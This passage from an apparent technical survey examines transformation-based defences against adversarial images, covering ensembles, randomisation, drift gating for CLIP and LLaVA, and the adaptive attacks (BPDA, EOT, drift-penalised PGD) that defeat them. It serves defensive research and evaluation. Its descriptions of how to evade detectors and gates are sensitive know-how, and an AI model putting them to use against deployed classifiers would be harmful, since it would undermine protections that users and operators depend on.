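The finding probably means that PGD aimed at the bare classifier produced images that were harder to detect than those from the team's BPDA attack. If so, the BPDA attack may have been poorly tuned. An attacker who knows the defence can always use that PGD attack, so a good adaptive attack at the same budget should do at least as well. The study cites Sitawarin and colleagues as evidence that BaRT's original test was weak, but Sitawarin and colleagues strengthened the test by computing better gradients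 through the defence, which plain PGD on the classifier doesn't do.

Near-perfect detection of fixed attacks has misled researchers before. An early version of feature squeezing reached 99.74% accuracy on a test set of half clean images and half fixed attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* then evaded the detector with adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues replied that these attacks needed very large changes, and that on handwritten digits at most 1% succeeded within a budget of 0.3. The detector therefore had some value against a limited attacker, but this became clear only after the adaptive attacks. The 2024 triples still need to be tested against adaptive attacks.

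### How far the results count against BaRT

The 2024 study obtained the 9% and 32% figures by comparing a network's prediction on a single transformed image with its prediction on the original. That network had not been fine-tuned on transformed images. BaRT classifies the transformed image itself, using a network that Raff and colleagues had fine-tuned on such images. The figures are therefore not failure rates for BaRT, and the same five operations could give quite different results in the two systems.

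The study also doesn't directly compare its triples with random sets of five. The closest it comes is a test of PGD on Inception V3, where the team describes the triples' results as similar to the near-perfect ones on CIFAR-10. The figures for the other ensembles in that test combine several lengths, so there is no separate figure for sets of five.

Still, the study gives a good reason not to choose operations at random. The failed ensemble of five described earlier included colour reduction and a YUV shift, which both ranked among the weakest operations against FGSM and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. A random draw will sometimes include operations this weak, which a designer could exclude by testing them first.

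### Three filters with the same weakness

Choosing the transformations with the highest individual scores tends to produce a set of similar operations. The Wiener filter, in its usual form, is a mean filter that smooths less near edges, and the median filter and Chambolle denoising also flatten small local differences. Rescaling is the only one of the five that isn't mainly a smoothing filter, so every triple contains at least two smoothing filters, and four of the ten triples contain only smoothing filters.

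If an attacker adds the same amount to every pixel, each of the four filters returns exactly its usual output plus that amount, provided no pixel reaches the end of its range. A change that varies slowly across the picture therefore passes through all four almost intact. Rescaling moves such a change slightly but doesn't remove it. The filters still force the attacker to give up fine patterns and perhaps make larger changes, but a second or third smoothing filter mostly blocks what the first already blocked.

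*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that control simulated machines from camera images, shows the same strengths and limits. Median filtering and JPEG compression gave the best recovery from fixed attacks because they remove fine patterns and keep broad shapes, but an attacker who accounts for the filter can shape the perturbation to survive it. Smoothing worked better when the machine had to slide a plate than when it had to balance a pole, partly because it could blur the thin pole that the controller needed to see.

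A designer could instead choose each new operation to catch attacks that the earlier ones miss. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested a three-by-three median filter alone. The filter exposed altered deepfakes when tested with the deepfake detector that the attacker had targeted. The signal collapsed on other detectors, and it did not separate attacks from ordinary JPEG-compressed photographs. The paper therefore makes a similar recommendation, which is to combine operations that respond differently to attacks and to compression.

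Xu and colleagues had already tried a varied set of transformations. They applied colour reduction, a median filter and non-local means to separate copies of the image and used the largest of the three scores. With thresholds tuned to the same 5% limit on false alarms, the combination had a detection rate of 84.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.6% for the best single filter, and 85.9% on ImageNet, compared with 81.6%. Those gains are small, but they were measured on fixed attacks, most of which the median filter already caught by itself.

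## Setting how far each transformation alters the input

Liu and colleagues ranked 33 operations without reporting the settings they used, but the same operation can be weak at one setting and strong at another.

The four-pixel classifier shows what happens when a setting is too mild or too severe. Suppose the defence blends each pixel with the average of its pair, and a is the average's share of the blend. The image is unchanged at a = 0, and a = 1 gives the full averaging used earlier. The classifier should accept all the images below, so each must score above 1.5.

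| Share of averaging (a) | Unattacked striped image | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The fixed attack fails once a passes about 0.58, and the classifier accepts the striped image until a reaches about 0.92, so any setting between those values handles both. But an attacker who knows the setting can lower the score to 1.4 or less at any value of a. Above a = 0.5, more averaging keeps lowering the striped image's score without further weakening this adaptive attack. A setting that looks ideal against a fixed attack may therefore be stronger than necessary, or useless, against an adaptive one.

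### Plotting the trade-off

A designer can choose the value of one parameter as follows:

1. Fix everything else, including the classifier, the attack and its budget.
2. Choose a range of values, from one that barely changes the image to one that clearly damages it.
3. At each value, measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy, attacking only images that the undefended classifier gets right.
4. For an adaptive test, compute the attack afresh at each value.
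5. Plot both curves, pick a value, and check it on images that played no part in the choice.

Clean accuracy usually falls as intensity rises. Robust accuracy rises at first and then falls too, once the images have lost too much content. Where to stop depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of all inputs is adversarial, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy

Researchers often pick the setting with the highest unweighted average of accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy on attacked inputs, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are attacks. This leads to stronger settings than most systems need, unless a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. When a defence has dozens of operations, each with its own parameters, designers need to automate the search for good settings.

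### Weak and strong noise on CLIP

The most detailed recent evidence on intensity comes from tests on CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers called features. CLIP classifies a photograph by finding the class whose caption has features closest to the photograph's. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) added random noise to images from eight collections, including pets, cars, textures and satellite pictures. The attack was fixed, because the attacker had full access to CLIP but no knowledge of the defence. It ran 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255.

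Without noise, CLIP correctly classified 76.1% of clean images and 0.01% of attacked ones. Noise of 4/255, the same size as the attack, gave no effective protection. Noise of 48/255 raised robust accuracy to 60.5%. Clean and robust accuracy then averaged 63.0%, so clean accuracy was about 65.5%, nearly 11 percentage points lower than without noise. By the formula above, adding this noise to every image raises overall accuracy only if at least about 15% of inputs are attacks of this kind.

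The team explains the result by measuring drift, the distance between an image's features before and after adding noise:

τ(x) = ‖F(x) − F(x + noise)‖

where F(x) stands for the features of image x. Under weak noise, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones. Under strong noise they drift much further, and their features move towards those of clean images with the same noise. Malik and colleagues suggest that an attack pushes an image into a small, fragile region of feature space. Weak noise leaves the image inside that region, while strong noise knocks it out.

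Two adversarially trained versions of CLIP fit this explanation. In both, clean and attacked images drift by similar amounts, and adding noise does not clearly improve robust accuracy. A noise level that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another, even against the same attack.

The kind of noise mattered less than its strength. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 gave a robust accuracy of 60.4%, almost the same as with uniform noise of 48/255, which has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Increasing the Gaussian noise eventually lowered both accuracies, while increasing the uniform noise helped throughout the tested range, possibly because that range stopped before the damage outweighed the benefit.

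### Noise on LLaVA

The same three researchers tested noise on LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model to caption images and answer questions about them. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), they used APGD-Ensemble, a multi-stage attack related to PGD, at a budget of 8/255. Without a defence, the attack cut the average CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, from 100.34 to 1.09, and accuracy on questions from 54.55% to zero.

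Adding noise raised both scores from near zero, with little loss on clean images. The team describes the new scores as comparable with those of LLaVA models built on adversarially trained image encoders, but this comparison is loose, since two of those models had caption scores of 13.03 and 41.57 under the same attack. Noise also raised the cosine similarity between the features of attacked images and those of the clean originals from 0.53 to 0.71.

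The attacker here was better informed than in the CLIP experiments. Malik and colleagues used EOT, averaging the attack over noisy copies drawn from a range that covered the defence's noise, and noise still helped. But they state that the gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", and they present noise as a practical black-box defence. Their use of "black-box" is unusual, because their attacker can read the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of what the user does to the image. Adding noise does not block gradients, so the remaining obstacle is its randomness, which an attacker can reduce by averaging over enough draws.

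### Treating only the images that drift

Strong noise damages clean images, so *Beyond False Stability* proposes treating only images that look attacked. The method, called drift gating, works as follows:

1. Compute the image's features.
2. Add noise of 24/255 to a copy and compute its features.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of features.
4. If the distance exceeds 0.85, apply a defence. Otherwise, use CLIP's ordinary prediction.

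Gating raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 63.0% to 66.6% when the defence was noise of 48/255. Malik and colleagues also put the gate in front of two existing defences. Test-time counterattack (TTC) makes a small change to the image that moves its features as far as possible from their starting point. Anchor-guided movement (AOM) averages the features of ten noisy copies, then moves the image's features towards that average and, at the setting shown here, past it. All figures are percentages under the same fixed attack as before.

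| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 0.01 |
| TTC on every image | 21.3 | 70.9 |
| TTC with its original weak-noise gate | 61.7 | 69.7 |
| TTC with the strong-noise gate | 73.2 | 69.6 |
| AOM on every image | 53.9 | 73.7 |
| AOM with the strong-noise gate | 72.9 | 72.4 |

The gate recovers most of the lost clean accuracy and gives up little robust accuracy. TTC's original gate selects images with unusually low drift under weak noise, and it wrongly selected more than a quarter of clean images. The strong-noise gate selected fewer than 10%. A false alarm also does less harm here than in a detector that rejects flagged images, because CLIP may still classify the treated image correctly. The team chose the threshold on the same eight datasets for which it reports results, which may inflate those results slightly, but gating also helped on ImageNet and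 four of its variants. On these, the gate raised the average of clean and robust accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for TTC, to 66.2%, and by 5.5 points for AOM, to 67.6%.

Some of the ungated figures can't be true measures of robustness. With AOM applied to every image, the classifier got 73.7% of attacked images right but only 53.9% of clean ones. The correction is designed to reverse an attack's push, which a clean image doesn't have. An attacker who knew about the defence could cause more errors by leaving the images unchanged than the attack did, so worst-case robust accuracy is at most 53.9%.

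### Choosing the noise level for each image

Drift gating decides whether to treat an image but uses the same strength for every image it treats. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found that no single noise level suits all attacks. Small perturbations called for little noise in the AOM-style correction, and larger ones for progressively more. Their defence therefore estimates a noise level for each image:

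1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to one copy and 0.05 to another, and measure the two drifts, d₁ and d₂.
2. Compute the relative increase, r = (d₂ − d₁)/d₁.
3. Set the noise level to σ = 0.03 + 0.042r.
4. Make ten copies with that much noise and average their features.
5. Slightly shift, blur and recolour another copy, add a little noise, and score how much CLIP's class probabilities change.
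6. If r plus this score is at least 0.7, move the image's features through the average and as far again beyond it. Otherwise, leave them unchanged.

For example, if the drift grows from 0.2 to 0.5, r is 1.5 and the noise level is 0.093. The score in step 5 helps with weak attacks, whose r values overlap with those of clean images.

To find the formula in step 3, the team attacked images from one collection, Caltech256, with ten-step PGD at four budgets. For each budget, they found the average r and the noise level that gave the best accuracy, then fitted a straight line to the four pairs. They used that line in all later tests.

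The table shows the average percentage accuracy over 12 collections. The attacker again had full access to CLIP but did not know about the defence. Defend-CLIP, the gated method with fixed noise, applies AOM's correction when r passes a threshold.

| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fixed noise, every image (AOM) | 50.60 | 55.86 | 49.62 | 30.83 | 13.33 |
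| Fixed noise, gated (Defend-CLIP) | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| Noise set per image, gated (ReACT-CLIP) | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

ReACT-CLIP sets the noise per image and also moves the features by 2.0 times the distance to the noisy average, while the two fixed-noise methods move them by 1.2 times. The comparison changes both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes to the improvement at large budgets.

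The flat robust accuracy also suggests that the attacks did not find the worst case. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 may use any perturbation allowed at 1/255, so worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget. Yet ReACT-CLIP's accuracy rises from 58.47% at 1/255 to 61.04% at 4/255. The defence recognises and reverses the larger fixed attacks more easily, and an attacker who knew this would choose a smaller change. The same reasoning applies to a test with 100 PGD steps on nine of the collections, where accuracy rose from 58.99% at 1/255 to 64.25% at 16/255.

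*FPT-Noise* (2025) also fits its noise to each image. It reports a gain of 52.41 percentage points in robust accuracy over undefended CLIP and a loss of 1.12 points on clean images. Its attacker used ten PGD steps at 1/255 and did not know about the defence, so the result has the same limitation.

### How a sweep can favour settings that are too strong

Malik and colleagues identify an error, which they call label leakage, in earlier intensity sweeps. It arises when testers attack images that the classifier already gets wrong. The attack pushes such an image away from its true label, and a strong correction that reverses this push can move the image into the right class for the first time. Testers then count this as a successful defence, although the attack did not cause the original error.

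In one sweep of correction strength, leakage raised apparent robust accuracy to 85.3% for a model that classified only 66.5% of clean images correctly. Accuracy rose with strength throughout, so a designer who chose by accuracy would always have picked the strongest setting. When the team corrected the same images without attacking them first, almost none moved into the right class. At Defend-CLIP's published setting, leakage added 3.7 percentage points at 1/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. ReACT-CLIP's own results avoid the problem because only images that CLIP classifies correctly were attacked. The protocol in *Beyond False Stability* does not exclude misclassified images, so its robust accuracies may be somewhat too high.

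### What gating saves and what it exposes

Drift gating adds one pass through the image encoder for every input, but it let 90.34% of clean images skip further treatment. Without a gate, AOM takes 11 passes per image, one for the original and ten for the noisy copies. With the gate, every clean image takes two passes and about one in ten takes ten more, for an average of about three. Gating does not save computation when the defence adds noise only once, because classifying one noisy copy takes one pass and the gate alone takes two.

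ReACT-CLIP takes 14 passes for every image because it makes its ten noisy copies before checking whether the image needs correction. The check requires only four passes and clears 95.44% of the clean images that CLIP classifies correctly, so running it first would reduce the average for those images to about 4.5 passes without changing any prediction.

The amount of computation saved also depends on how people use the system. An attacker can deliberately send images that trigger the gate, which raises the number of passes with AOM from about three to 12, even if CLIP classifies every image correctly.

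A more serious weakness is that any image below the threshold goes to undefended CLIP. An attacker who knows about the gate can look for a perturbation δ that causes an error while keeping drift low, by maximising

J(x + δ) − λ · max(0, τ(x + δ) − 0.85)

where J is the classifier's error, λ sets the penalty for excess drift, and the attacker averages τ over many draws of noise. If this succeeds, the strength of the defence behind the gate makes no difference. The attacker's task is still harder than fooling bare CLIP, because the wrong answer has to come with features that stay stable under strong noise. The published accuracies don't show how much harder, since the attackers in those tests did not know about the gate.

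Malik and colleagues justify their choice of attacker partly by arguing that the gate uses noise only to detect attacks, while the defences behind it start from the original image. But attackers can target the detector too, as they did with feature squeezing. ReACT-CLIP's check combines two signals, which may make it harder to evade, but at a budget of 1/255 it missed 6.76% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

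## Deciding how many transformations to combine

After setting the intensity of each operation, a designer chooses how many to use and how to connect them. The operations can run in a chain, as in BaRT, or in parallel branches, like the 30 random crops used by Guo and colleagues. Each branch applies one operation or a short chain to its own copy of the input, and a vote or an average merges the predictions.

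Damage builds up in a chain because later operations cannot restore detail that an earlier one removed. If each operation made the classifier fail on 5% of the clean images it would otherwise get right, and these failures were independent, then after ten operations it would still classify about 60% of those images correctly. Training on transformed images can prevent much of this loss, and BaRT's clean accuracy was the same with ten operations as with five. Each added branch requires another model run, but each copy is damaged only by its own operations.

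### What a vote can gain

Suppose five branches each classify 70% of attacked images correctly, and the defence needs at least three of them to choose the right label. If their errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If five branches are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five are right. With eleven such branches, that chance would be 92%. But five branches with the same accuracy can give very different results when their errors are related.

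| Where the five branches fail | Vote is right |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 84% |
| Together on 20% of images, independently on the rest | 79% |
| Together on the same 30% of images | 70% |
| Exactly three of them on half of the images, none on the other half | 50% |

In the second row, adding branches cannot raise the result above 80%. In the last row, the attacker fools a different set of three branches on each image and does not try to fool a fourth.

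Voting can also reduce accuracy when the branches are weak. If five independent branches are each right on 40% of images, at least three are right on only 32%. The correct label can still win with fewer than three votes if the wrong votes are split among several classes.

An attacker can push the branches towards shared failures by adding up their errors and following the gradient of the total. A linear approximation shows how much the branches can resist. Suppose each one fails once the perturbation has moved its score by a fixed amount, all their gradients have the same length, and any two gradients have cosine similarity ρ. The shortest perturbation that fools all n branches, measured in L2, is then longer than the one for a single branch by a factor of

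√( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

If ρ is 0, five branches force the attacker to use a perturbation 2.2 times as long. If ρ is 0.25, the factor is 1.6, and even an unlimited number of branches would only double the length. A majority vote is even easier to beat, since the attacker can ignore nearly half the branches.

### Small ensembles and adaptive attacks

In 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* measured how large a change an attacker needed to beat several defences, separately and together. The team sampled 100 test images from each dataset, kept those the classifier got right, and searched for small L2 changes with full knowledge of the defence. One target was feature squeezing, with colour reduction and a two-by-two median filter in separate branches. All attacks on defended classifiers succeeded on every image. The table gives the average length of the change, with pixel values scaled from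 0 to 1.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination required a change 23% larger than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it required a smaller change, probably because the attack on colour reduction was weaker. An image that evades the detector gets nearly the same wrong prediction in every branch, so it should almost always fool colour reduction alone too, and an equally good attack on colour reduction should have found changes about as small. When attacking colour reduction, the team ignored the rounding of colours when computing gradients and only checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier.

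The team also attacked two ensembles that don't transform the input. One, built for MNIST, had a general classifier and 20 specialists that each classified only some of the digits. For any target digit, 11 of the 21 networks could predict it, and the attack made all 11 predict a randomly chosen wrong digit. This took an average image change of 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier. In the linear approximation, 11 networks with unrelated gradients would have required more than three times the single-classifier change.

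The other ensemble flagged an image if any of three separately designed detectors did. On CIFAR-10, it raised the change an attacker had to make to an image from 0.11 to 0.18. Images built to evade one detector also evaded the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Images built to evade another detector evaded the remaining two only 21% and 18% of the time, so the detectors differed, but not enough to stop an attack aimed at all three.

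### Many branches, each with its own classifier

Meng, Su and colleagues, in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, replied that the earlier ensembles were too small and too uniform. They describe those ensembles as having fewer than three components, although one had 21 networks. Their defence, ATHENA, has 72 branches for MNIST. Each branch applies one transformation and has its own network, trained on images transformed the same way.

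To show the effect of size, they added branches in three orders (best first, worst first and random) and counted an image as correct if any branch got it right. The test used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary between classes. The ensemble needed two branches to pass 95% accuracy at the weakest attack setting, five at the middle setting and 57 at the strongest. With better branches, it took fewer to reach a given accuracy. But a real defence has no way to tell which branch is right, and under this scoring rule an extra branch can never lower accuracy. All three curves had to rise and finish at the same point.

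When branches were added at random and combined with real voting rules, accuracy under fixed attacks usually rose with ensemble size. Under the strongest DeepFool attack, however, it rose and then fell. In that case, 65 of the 72 branches were right less than half the time and a few came close to 60%, but no full ensemble exceeded 50%, so the best single branch would have beaten all 72 together. Under the strongest FGSM attack, ensembles passed 75% even though 47 branches were below 50%, perhaps because those branches' wrong votes were spread across different answers.

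Picking the best branches in advance is hard because their ranking depends on the attack. Meng's team compared the rankings under different families of attack and often found low or negative correlations.

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) used 22 branches to extend the tests to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They drew random ensembles of 2 to 14 branches and repeated the experiment five times. Under one fixed Carlini-Wagner attack, the error rate of the worst draw fell from 50% to 26% as the ensembles grew. Larger ensembles therefore help partly by reducing the risk from an unlucky draw, which a designer could also do by testing the branches and leaving out the worst.

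The advantage shrank when the attacker knew the branches. On MNIST, accuracy under majority vote fell from 99.44% to 6%. The attacker added an FGSM perturbation against one branch they had not yet fooled, then another, until they had fooled 65 branches or reached a size limit. The average perturbation had an L2 norm 85% as large as the image's. On CIFAR-100, perturbations limited to 27.5% of the image's L2 norm fooled the majority vote on 71.8% of images, compared with 7.4% at a limit of 5%.

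Meng and colleagues argue that such attacks are slow, at 610 seconds per MNIST image, and easy to detect, since a separate detector caught 89.8% of them. But the attacker did not try to evade that detector. Stacking one-step perturbations is also an inefficient way to fool 72 networks, so a better attack might need less time and smaller changes to the image.

Each new branch adds another network to train and store, so memory grows in proportion to the number of branches. Total computation also grows, but the delay for each image needn't if all the branches run at once, because it then depends on the slowest branch.

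### Which branches supply the resistance

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) divides the same set of 72 transformations into 14 reversible ones (shifts, flips and quarter or half turns) and 58 irreversible ones, including filters, noise and compression. A reversible transformation keeps all the information in the image, so a network trained on flipped digits learns essentially the same task as one trained on upright digits.

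PGD images built for one reversible branch fooled another about 60% of the time on average. Attacking only the branch that shifts digits up and to the left cut the accuracy of the majority vote of all 14 branches from 99.70% to 16.74%. Another attack computed a perturbation for each branch it had not yet fooled and merged them, giving more weight to branches whose perturbations transferred well. This cut accuracy to 16.65% with perturbations about half as large. Merging mattered most for DeepFool, whose perturbations are more specific to one network. DeepFool left the vote's accuracy above 99% when aimed at a single branch, but one way of merging its perturbations lowered it to 15.68%.

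They then varied the number of branches and tested the defence on PGD images computed on an undefended network, with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range. The table shows the majority vote's percentage accuracy on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of ten classes of clothing pictures.

| Branches | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 14 reversible | 33.24 | 9.20 |
| 14 irreversible | 50.81 | 11.94 |
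| 28 irreversible | 51.22 | 11.51 |
| 42 irreversible | 47.54 | 12.63 |
| 56 irreversible | 48.92 | 10.77 |

On MNIST, changing the kind of transformation made a difference of 18 percentage points, while quadrupling the number of irreversible branches made almost no difference. On clothing, every ensemble did about as well as random guessing. ATHENA had looked much stronger partly because its PGD attacks on MNIST used budgets of at most 0.1, which most single branches could withstand.

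The irreversible branches may be weaker than these figures suggest. Liao and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks only on the reversible branches, because they considered it impossible to carry a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation. BPDA does this approximately, and Athalye and colleagues had already used it against such defences in 2018.

### Weighting copies by how well they agree

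Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, combine short chains with branches in a method called SAFER. It protects classifiers that keep adjusting to unlabelled inputs while in use, where an attacked image can also spoil later predictions. SAFER works as follows:

1. Make four altered copies of the image, each with a random chain of at most three operations. At least one operation in each chain must blur the image or remove its high frequencies.
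2. Compute the classifier's features for the original and the four copies.
3. Score each version by how strongly its features correlate, on average, with those of the other versions, and set negative scores to zero.
4. Drop the version with the lowest score and average the remaining predictions, weighted by score.

The method calculates the scores over a batch of 64 images, so it drops the same version, such as the unaltered original, for the whole batch.

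Koziak and Guo tested SAFER on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attacker ran PGD at 8/255 on a separate model and did not see the deployed one. All accuracies are percentages.

| Defence | No images attacked | All images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35 | 27.83 |
| JPEG compression alone | 84.59 | 75.82 |
| Five versions, equal weights | 84.34 | 76.78 |
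| Five versions, weighted by agreement | 84.46 | 78.36 |
| Five versions, weighted, lowest dropped | 84.55 | 79.83 |

JPEG compression alone provides 48 of the 52 percentage points that SAFER gains under attack. Gaining the other four requires five passes per image instead of one.

In a more detailed test on the paintings, accuracy improved as the number of altered copies rose from one to four, with the largest gain from the second copy. Chains of more than three operations lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. BaRT did better under attack with ten operations than with five, but its network was trained on images transformed this way. The best chain length therefore depends on both the classifier's training and the operations.

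SAFER's protection largely disappeared when the attacker computed gradients through the defence. On the paintings, SAFER had kept 73% accuracy under the transferred PGD attack. EOT with one random draw per step cut this to about 13–18%, and eight draws cut it to 6–7%, compared with 1–2% for the undefended classifier. The weighting rule made little difference. The EOT attacker also had the deployed model's gradients, so knowledge of the transformations explains only part of the fall.

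In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in a defence that merges predictions from a network's inner layers at several noisy resolutions. Adaptive attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They found that the randomness and the merging method had hidden useful gradients from earlier attacks.

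### Why three strong operations can look sufficient

Liu and colleagues (2024) report near-perfect detection with three strong operations, while *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes successful attacks on every small ensemble it tried. Both can be right, because only the 2017 attacks were designed with the defence in mind. The measures also differ, since Liu and colleagues report detection rates and the 2017 paper reports how large the change to the input was when the attack succeeded.

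On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attacks that evaded the combined feature-squeezing detector changed images about as much as FGSM did at the smallest budget in the 2024 study, so larger changes don't explain the conflict there. The adaptive perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.60. The smallest FGSM budget, 0.01 of the pixel range, gives a length of about 0.55 on an image with 3,072 values, and the study's larger budgets were five and ten times that size.

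The two studies also differ in which operations were strong. The median filter was among the four best at detecting fixed attacks, and colour reduction was among the four worst. Under adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the median filter didn't increase the required change, while colour reduction appeared to more than quadruple it. The weak attack on colour reduction inflates that figure, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose three operations from a ranking based on fixed attacks.

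### When to stop adding operations

A designer can settle the number by testing each addition against an attack rebuilt for the enlarged defence. If R(S) is the robust accuracy of a set of operations S under such an attack, the gain from adding operation t is R(S + t) − R(S). The procedure is:

1. Fix the perturbation budget, the test images and the lowest acceptable clean accuracy.
2. Start with the operation that has the highest robust accuracy on its own under an adaptive attack.
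3. Try each remaining candidate as the next link in the chain and as a new branch. Rebuild the attack each time.
4. Also try the images that beat the smaller defence, and count a test image as lost if either attack succeeds.
5. Take the candidate with the largest gain and repeat the test with more attack steps and more random draws. Reject it if the gain disappears, because the addition had only made the attack harder to run.
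6. Stop when no candidate offers a gain that exceeds sampling error and justifies its cost.

Sampling error can hide a small gain. If adding a transformation corrects the classification of 40 of 1,000 test images but causes errors on 20 others, robust accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. With 100 images and the same proportions, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the designer couldn't tell whether the added transformation helped.

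The designer also has to weigh any loss of clean accuracy. By the earlier formula, adding a transformation that gains five points of robust accuracy and loses one point of clean accuracy raises overall accuracy only if more than a sixth of all inputs are attacks.

The 2017 measurements allow a rough test of the rule, using the size of the change an attacker needs instead of robust accuracy. On MNIST, adding the median filter to colour reduction increased that change by 23%, which might justify another pass. On CIFAR-10, almost all the images that beat the pair would also have beaten colour reduction alone, so the filter showed no gain. The designer would need a better attack on colour reduction before deciding whether to keep the filter.

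## Deciding whether to randomise the transformations

After choosing the operations, their intensity and their number, a designer can have the defence apply them the same way every time or randomise something for each input, such as their order or settings. Switching between the two is easy. A starting number called a seed determines a program's random draws, so resetting the seed to the same value before each input turns a random defence into a fixed one.

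### The case for a fresh draw

The usual argument for randomness, which Raff and colleagues made for BaRT, is that a perturbation tuned to one random draw of transformations may fail on the next.

Randomness also forces black-box attackers who learn from the model's answers to make more queries. Suppose changing one pixel shifts the classifier's score by 0.001, while the random draws make the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two queries would reveal the shift if the defence were fixed, but with a random defence the attacker needs about 20,000 queries with the changed pixel and 20,000 without it to estimate the shift with a standard error of half its size. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) similarly scales the classifier's output scores at random to hinder attacks that depend on them. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*,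 agree that randomness hinders attackers with few queries, but warn that an attacker may work out which operations the defence uses and then average over them on their own computer, unless the designer keeps changing the pool.

Some random defences also come with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, whose standard form Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If a single noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change with an L2 length below

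σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of an unlimited vote. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, the guaranteed length is 0.64, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 per pixel allows changes up to 1.74 long, so this guarantee would cover only some of them. The program has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

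The guarantee comes from averaging over all possible draws of the noise, not from surprising the attacker. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a classifier that does this is deterministic, even though each draw is random. Estimating the average still requires fresh noise. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that the guarantee lapses if the program reuses noise that the attacker knows, because the attacker could fit a perturbation to those particular noisy copies of the input.

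### Breaking defences with one draw per step

EOT became the standard attack on random defences, but Gao and colleagues tested whether attackers needed it. They reran attacks that had broken five defences, this time with one random draw per step, and in three cases they also used smaller steps. The original attacks, which used EOT, had all succeeded on every image.

| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
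|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops (Guo and colleagues) | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 30,000 | 200 | 100% |
| Switching off neurons at random | 5,000 | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100,000 | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 4,000 | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Only the defences of Guo and Xie classify randomly transformed images. The defence that keeps the largest activations is deterministic, and Gao's team included it because the earlier attack had relied on averaging over added noise. The team also tested a simple defence that rotates each image by up to 90 degrees in either direction. At a budget of 8/255, an attack with 50 steps and one random draw per step succeeded every time, as did one with ten steps and five draws per step.

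An attack that takes many small steps already averages over the random draws, because their errors partly cancel over the steps. Averaging several draws within each step, as EOT does, helped only when the draws varied a lot. Against an ImageNet classifier that added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack using 1,000 gradients succeeded on 40.3% of images when it averaged ten draws at each of 100 steps, and on 34.8% when it used one draw at each of 1,000 steps.

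### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also measured how training a classifier on transformed images affects the protection. They used a reduced version of BaRT with up to six operations (noise, two kinds of blur, swirling, colour reduction and a disturbance of the image's frequencies) and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fine-tuning restored clean accuracy to above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%, even though the attack took only 200 steps and didn't use EOT.

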